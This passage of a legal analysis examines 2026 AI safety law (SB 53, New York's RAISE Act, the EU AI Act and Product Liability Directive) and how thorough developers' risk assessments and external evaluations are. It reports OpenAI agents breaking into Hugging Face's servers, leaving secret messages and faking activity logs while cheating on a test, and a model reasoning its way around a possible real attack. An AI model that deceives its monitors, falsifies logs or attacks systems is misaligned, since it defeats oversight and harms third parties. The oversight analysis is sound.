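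In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. If a company writes that it believes its safeguards are adequate, investors can reasonably assume that somebody has checked them. A thin pre-release risk assessment could make that opinion misleading, even if it is honest.

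People disagree about how candid Anthropic was. Mills calls the risk factors in its filing the wildest in the history of stock-market listings. They run to nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing, though length doesn't establish candour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by a writer who follows AI safety, argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. If shareholders later sued because Anthropic had given up revenue for safety, any understatement of that willingness could matter more than any understatement of the danger.

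None of these warnings binds the people a model might injure. A hospital patient or the owner of a hacked server didn't buy shares and never agreed to take the risk. They can use the filing as evidence, since courts generally admit a company's own statements against it. The passage on insurance helps them apply the Hand formula, because Anthropic itself describes there how large the loss (L) could be. The filing also can't correct a misleading sales pitch. Customers don't read registration statements, and if a developer told them its agents were under control while warning investors that they might not be, a regulator would compare the two statements.

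The filing's specific disclosures help an injured person's case more than its general warnings do. A warning about human extinction does little to explain why a particular agent deleted a company's files. The account of a model taking over someone else's system is much more useful to a person later harmed by a similar failure, because it shows that Anthropic knew by October 2026 that such a failure was possible.

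Leaving the incidents out would not have hidden them from such a plaintiff permanently. Anyone who gets far enough in a lawsuit can demand the internal records, and hiding four break-ins from investors would also have created a section 11 claim. Disclosure mostly let plaintiffs learn of the incidents sooner. That matters because plaintiffs have to allege what a company knew before they can see its files, and some cases end at that stage for lack of detail. The nonprofits did not have this problem because Anthropic repeated the insurance warning in an amended filing on 10 November, and they quoted the warning in their complaint two days later.

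## What changes when a law makes companies follow rules they wrote themselves?

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a developer doesn't, the state can seek a penalty without proving that the breach hurt or misled anyone, which makes its case simpler than a negligence or consumer-protection suit. But the developer still decides what its framework requires. People injured by a model can't sue for the penalty, though they can try to use the breach as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary lawsuit.

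### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses external assessors, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and simply requires developers to explain whether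 and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could comply by setting very high thresholds and following them.

The developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework. It can change the framework at any time without announcing the change in advance, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it did under the framework, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

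SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework may be excused for saying it complied, but it has still failed to comply.

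"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three listed things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The suicides and shootings behind the current lawsuits against OpenAI are far below that scale.

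Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The Assembly committee's analysis lists an earlier maximum of $10 million. It also shows that legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and added the good-faith exception to meet opponents' concerns.

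### Why the July incidents didn't have to be reported

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

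Most of the definition requires actual harm. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from the break-in, or damage close to $1 billion.

Even if nobody is injured, an incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like this kind of deception. OpenAI was running a test at the time, but it was testing hacking ability, not deception, so the exception doesn't clearly apply.

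The harder question is whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state could reasonably think it didn't, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test. But about 700 of them joined an attack on another company's servers, and SB 53 lists both autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, so a court might have disagreed with the office.

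OpenAI could also have broken the law without a reportable incident. A framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI promised monitoring in its framework and didn't carry it out, the state could seek a penalty for that alone. However, the caption of the attorney general's November suit lists only other laws.

The state may not know how well companies are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An outsider can compare a framework with a system card but can't see whether staff ran a test properly. SB 53 protects employees who handle these risks if they blow the whistle, but the legislature removed contractors from that protection.

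### What California has changed since

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

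*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as saying that the extra costs could be a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. Kimura thinks the safeguards may be necessary anyway. The objection is weaker because SB 53 doesn't require start-ups below the $500 million line to follow a framework.

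California did pass two related laws that September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not audit compliance with state law. These laws determine who may audit a developer but don't require every developer to have an audit. Illinois went further in July with a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

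Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an order on 18 September to speed up the state's oversight, pursue independent safety audits and advance a proposed emergency "kill switch", as Cirrone (2026) reports in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*. These measures do not appear to have changed SB 53's definition of an incident or added the monitoring duty OpenAI asked for. *Trust but Verify*, a November report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) on carrying out the law, still urged California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

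Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, undergo annual audits and be able to shut their models down. SB 53 has no such general duty of care, so disputes under it are about the wording of companies' own documents.

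### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the model lacked the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. Examples of misalignment include a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

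OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in its tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

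The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't be sure of this, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, the advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

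If OpenAI's reading is correct, the company had no duty to add the safeguards. If that reading is wrong, the ambiguity may excuse the company for stating that it complied, if the statement was reasonable, but not for leaving out the safeguards. The ambiguity could still lower the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

SB 53 doesn't specify how to interpret an unclear framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the same approach would make sense here, since a developer that benefits from its own vagueness has little reason to write clearly. But a framework isn't a contract, and a judge might instead ask how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the release, which would make internal emails more important than the system card.

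Even OpenAI's reading leaves the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI told Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests while it develops better ones. The duty to add safeguards therefore depends on the company's judgement, and the state would have to show that this judgement was wrong or that nobody really made it. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

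### The missing risk tiers

In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It will then give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier requires different safeguards.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not assigned these tiers for three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the system cards. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that companies can choose their own rules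 under SB 53, but "you have to follow through with it".

OpenAI again said it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements".

This accusation looks harder to answer than the one in February because it involves less interpretation. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have skipped a step in its framework. If it assigned them but didn't publish them, the problem is that SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a developer carries out under its framework.

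OpenAI's best reply is probably that it did the same work under another name. That is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, since it rated Astra at its highest level and delayed the release to strengthen the safeguards. It is weaker for loss of control. OpenAI has tested for related problems, such as whether a model can evade monitoring, but listing test results is not the same as deciding which tier the model belongs in and what safeguards it needs. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't apply, because SB 53 defines a framework as procedures for catastrophic risks, and its list of those risks doesn't include manipulation.

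The law also doesn't define what counts as one violation. Three releases could count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, while counting each missing tier separately would give twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million. Neither amount would worry OpenAI much. A finding that it broke its own safety rules could cost it more, since plaintiffs in other cases would quote that finding.

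### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic says it keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework because the voluntary policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

Companies have a good reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the legally binding document. If a company could be fined for missing any target it published, it would publish easier targets. A separate voluntary policy lets it set ambitious targets and revise them as it learns. It also lets the company keep its most demanding promises in a document the state can't easily enforce, and limit the binding one to what it is sure it can do.

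Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures that companies can't abandon their safety practices "quietly". Two months later, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its voluntary policy. It did so publicly, but if SB 53 covers only the compliance framework, the law didn't apply to that change.

A company may not be able to choose which of its documents counts as its framework. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and both of Anthropic's documents and both of OpenAI's fit that description. The attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework is also binding, citing OpenAI's statement that it is the foundation of the company's approach. OpenAI could reply that the law requires "a" framework and that it has published one. In February, before the newer document existed, the Midas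 Project based its case on the Preparedness Framework.

A policy that a company calls voluntary still has legal effects. SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk applies to anything a developer says, including in a voluntary policy. In a negligence case, a Californian jury could probably see both the voluntary policy and the legally required framework under *Dillenbeck*, and a plaintiff would use whichever was stricter. A company's compliance with a legal minimum it wrote itself is weak evidence of care, so its defence might benefit more from showing that it met a demanding voluntary target.

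### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than SB 53, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text based on SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

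The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and it leaves enforcement to the attorney general. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that oversees developers and can make rules. That office could eventually specify what a framework must contain, which would reduce the companies' control over the standard.

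### What signing the EU's Code proves

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies' conduct more directly. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

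The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories still write their own frameworks and set their own thresholds, but the Code is much more specific than SB 53. They must assess four named risks and define tiers for each. They must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release, and normally have independent evaluators test it. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if no one is injured. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description better than California's,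 although it isn't clear that the duty covers a model the developer is still testing internally.

The Code's four risks also appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which suggests that the framework's tiers came from the Code. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and reported them confidentially to the AI Office. That might satisfy the EU, but SB 53 requires a public summary. By using one document for both places, OpenAI may have given California a way to enforce a promise it made mainly for Europe.

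Signing the Code is only a promise to follow it, and the drafters wrote that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The main benefit of signing is that a company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while a company that hasn't signed, like Meta, has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The AI Act offers a stronger protection, a presumption of compliance, to companies that follow a formal European standard, but no such standard appears to exist yet for these models.

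In a private lawsuit, a company's signature on the Code would probably help the injured person more than the company. It shows that the company considered the Code's precautions feasible, so a company that skipped one would struggle to argue that it was impractical.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

None of these laws provides compensation for injuries, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive does. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and AI systems, so European claimants won't have to argue about whether a chatbot is a product. Models already on the market by that date will stay under the 1985 directive unless the developer substantially modifies them.

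The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But the court must presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can then try to prove that the product wasn't defective.

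Breaking the Code of Practice wouldn't trigger this presumption, because the Code is voluntary. The AI Act's duties are mandatory, but it is doubtful whether a duty to assess risks is a safety requirement for the product. The claimant would also have to show that the duty was intended to prevent the kind of injury they suffered. Systemic risks can spread widely through society, and a court might decide that rules about them weren't intended to protect an individual teenager from harm caused by a conversation. The presumption fits the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems better, such as AI in medical devices, because those rules set requirements for the system itself.

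Other parts of the directive may matter more for frontier models. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its pre-release tests. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

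Because liability is strict, testing records matter mainly for one narrow defence. It protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so it isn't enough that the company's own tests found nothing. The defence also fails if the system card describes the defect, and individual countries may choose not to allow it.

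### Could a breach count as negligence?

SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so an injured Californian can still sue for negligence. That plaintiff would want to use negligence per se, the rule that treats breaking certain statutes as carelessness.

In California, that rule is a presumption in section 669 of the Evidence Code. A jury presumes that the defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, the statute was designed to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. OpenAI's ambiguity argument would be more useful for rebutting this presumption than against the attorney general.

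The attorney general's exclusive right to seek penalties probably doesn't stop plaintiffs from using the statute in a negligence suit. In *Sierra-Bay Federal Land Bank Association v. Superior Court* (1991), a California appeals court explained that such plaintiffs are suing for negligence and using the statute to prove part of the claim, so the statute doesn't have to provide a right to sue.

The size of the harm is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer leaves out a cyber safeguard that its framework requires, and its model then attacks a clinic's computers on its own, injuring three patients. The developer has broken SB 53, but it can argue that the legislature wanted to prevent only disasters that injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The patients could reply that the same danger can cause a small disaster or a large one, and the safeguard was meant to stop both. The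 developer's argument seems stronger, because legislators chose those numbers deliberately and left smaller harms to other laws.

A developer could add that SB 53 is a disclosure law. In their findings, legislators wrote that they intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". That suggests they saw care as a separate matter, which general negligence law would still govern.

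Courts may also hesitate to apply negligence per se because the developer wrote the rules. The doctrine makes sense when a legislature has decided what care requires, as with the fence around a hotel pool. California's legislature told OpenAI to follow its own thresholds but never approved them. If every breach were presumed careless, a developer with a strict framework would be worse off than one that behaved the same way under a lax one. Indiana's Supreme Court wanted to avoid that result in *Wright*.

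Purely clerical breaches are the weakest basis for a claim. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient was paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence didn't show negligence, and that the patient had to prove the treatment itself was careless. New York later changed this rule for unlicensed medical practice. Similarly, leaving a risk tier out of a system card wouldn't injure anyone, though failing to apply the safeguards that the tier required might.

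A plaintiff could more realistically use a breach as ordinary evidence. *Dillenbeck* already allows jurors to consider a company's own safety rules, and SB 53 makes those rules more persuasive, because a company can hardly dismiss them as aspirations when the law required it to follow them. The legislature also found that major developers had made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", which should help a plaintiff prove that using them is industry custom.

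Private plaintiffs might also use the Unfair Competition Law to stop a continuing breach. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let customers base such a claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under that law directly. Plaintiffs would need to have lost money because of the developer's breach, but if they won, a judge could order the developer to follow its framework. Complying with that order could cost a large company far more than a $1 million penalty.

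In New York courts, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se, but breaking a regulation is usually only some evidence of negligence. A developer that breached its framework would argue that the RAISE Act's duty is too general for negligence per se. If the new state office wrote a detailed rule about testing, the duty would be specific enough, but breaking it would still usually be only some evidence of negligence because the rule would be a regulation.

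In Europe, someone who can't use the Product Liability Directive, such as a business whose servers were attacked by a model, would have to sue under national law. Germany's close equivalent to negligence per se is section 823(2) of its Civil Code, which makes anyone who culpably breaks a protective law liable for the resulting damage. A protective law must protect individuals as well as the general public, and German courts would have to decide whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk meet that test.

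## How thorough are the risk assessments in practice?

The most thorough risk assessments run to nearly 200 pages and include findings that embarrass the companies that wrote them. But frontier developers decide what to assess, how much outsiders may see and whether a bad result delays a release. These choices matter legally because a court may give a thin assessment as little weight as the barge owner's perfunctory pump inspections received in *The T.J. Hooper*.

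No court appears to have ruled on what an adequate AI risk assessment looks like. A judge or regulator could start with five questions:

- Did it cover the right risks? A study of biological weapons is little help in a suit over a suicide. Risks from use inside the company count too, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.
- Was there enough time? The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned tests of GPT-4o into a week, while OpenAI says its testing was thorough.
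- Was anyone independent involved? A jury has more reason to trust a finding if the people who made it had nothing to gain from the release.
- Could a bad result have stopped or delayed the release? If not, the assessment was a formality.
- Did the company update it when the facts changed? An assessment can be sound in July and misleading by October.

### Grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the most detailed grading of safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

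Scores were low in every area, with medians ranging from 16% for identifying risks to 21% for treating them, mostly through safeguards. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

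Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting all the best practices they found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. A plaintiff's lawyer could use this to argue that competitors had already promised precautions that the defendant hadn't. The defendant could reply that SaferAI built the criteria on its own earlier proposal, and that nobody should expect a young industry to score as well as aviation. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for a young industry.

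The scores measure what companies wrote, and their staff may do more or less than that. Companies also got credit in the study for having a commitment, regardless of its quality. The scores are already dated. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its 34% is for the old version.

An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tried to grade companies' conduct. It turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 did much better than the eight that joined that September. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

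A company could have guarded its weights well and still received that zero, because the rubric counted only precautions that the company disclosed. The study is best read as a record of the voluntary period, since it came out before SB 53 and before any of the models now in dispute over that law.

Neither study would show a jury whether a particular assessment was sound. METR (2026), a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, came closer to doing so in May, when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

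Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

The weak survey did no damage. But if Anthropic relied on a similar survey for a more capable model and reached the wrong conclusion, a plaintiff could use METR's review to show that the company already knew about the weakness.

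### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its next Risk Report, a 186-page document covering the company's models up to 15 July. According to a blogger's reading of the report for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), two of the four risk ratings went up, but neither rose above "low". The rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings moved from "very low" to "low".

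The report covers the same three kinds of risk as Anthropic's voluntary policy, so it would be almost irrelevant to a lawsuit over a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

Anthropic's treatment of internal use is better. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which it has no plans to release. Under its policy, Anthropic has to cover an internal model only if it decides the model's risks significantly exceed those already covered. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

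The most serious disclosure involved Anthropic's classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, they did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. During that period, Anthropic published its February Risk Report, apparently without knowing about the gap, and Stelling and colleagues gave the company their top score.

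Contractors are presumably easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the added danger may have been small. But anyone relying on the February assessment would have thought the classifiers were working throughout. A company that lists a safeguard without checking that it is switched on everywhere is open to the same criticism as the barge owner with his pumps.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic's staff had enough time for their risk assessments. A Risk Report isn't tied to a particular model, so staff don't have to rush it to meet a launch date, but customers are already using many of the models it covers. A new model's pre-release assessment is usually in its system card, which must be ready by launch.

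Anthropic's best tests of research ability have saturated, a problem that more time would not have solved. Models now score so close to the maximum that the tests can't show how much better a new model is. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

METR reviewed the section on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. The review came out on 20 October, more than two months after the report.

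Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past its threshold for automated research and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully assess the conclusions. The company's leaders, its board or its trust decide whether a report is that heavily redacted. The trust can also ask for a review in other cases.

Anthropic's outside reviewers have little chance to stop a release. They receive an assessment at about the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier but hasn't promised to. Its pause in November shows that it is willing to delay releases, but Anthropic made that decision itself.

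The Risk Report also went out of date quickly. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, describes incidents that Anthropic found in its test records. The earliest, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in and eight days after the report's cut-off date. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

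An assessment of what Anthropic knew on 15 July would have missed all of this. Under the policy, a Risk Report may include later information but doesn't have to include all of it. Anthropic could therefore follow its policy and still publish an outdated account of its risks. In a negligence case, the plaintiff would argue that Anthropic should have read the transcripts sooner.

Readers of the public version also knew less than the company did. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. That factor matters because Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as one way of crossing its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public statement with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely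 to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The public statement matched the central estimate, so it would be hard to call false. But it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure Anthropic was about it. Under *Omnicare*, that kind of omission could be a legal problem in a share offering. Three months later, Anthropic's amended prospectus told investors that it had met the threshold.

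Reactions to the report have still been fairly positive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it moderately reassuring because Anthropic had disclosed mistakes it could have kept quiet. His judgement depends on the company not having left out anything worse, which readers of the public version cannot check.

### An OpenAI system card for comparison

In August 2026 OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 system card to cover the launch of two models. The company found that neither reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it applied the safeguards described in the original card to both.

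OpenAI tested the models' abilities at maximum reasoning effort to find their upper limit. It ran the safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting, because that is closest to how most people use ChatGPT. For the first time, it included tests of how the models behave with users under 18.

These tests would be far more relevant to a family suing over a chatbot than anything in Anthropic's Risk Report. The family would also ask whether the models behave as well at the higher settings. OpenAI could answer that it tested the setting that affected the most people. That is a reasonable way to use limited time, but the answer would be weaker if the injured person had used a different setting.

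OpenAI published its card at launch and covered everyday harms, but assessing models at launch is a poor way to catch what an unfinished model does during internal testing. Anthropic looked at internal use and argued for an overall level of risk, but did not time its assessment to a release. A developer that wanted to prove due diligence would need both kinds of assessment. Other tests and reports fill part of OpenAI's gap, although the Midas Project alleges that the company skipped the risk tiers it had promised for GPT-5.6.

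### Letting outsiders in

Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot examine by questioning a model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

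In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives METR's terms at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors, each with its own subject: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly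 for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work.

The terms differ in ways that affect how much the results would be worth as evidence:

| Arrangement | Access | What the company can redact | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material in set categories, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto |
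| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

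OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

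Of Apollo's rules, the one about employees causes the most difficulty for anyone who wants to find out what OpenAI knew. If a researcher tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can't publish that on the researcher's word alone. It can ask OpenAI to confirm the claim and, if OpenAI declines, report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. A plaintiff's lawyer would then know what to investigate.

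Transluce's terms would create a similar record. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and refused, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, the committee of the OpenAI foundation's board that oversees safety. If Transluce found a serious danger, OpenAI could hardly claim later that nobody senior knew about it. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger loss, because the Hugging Face break-in happened inside the company, and Transluce could not tell the public what it found about a model in that position.

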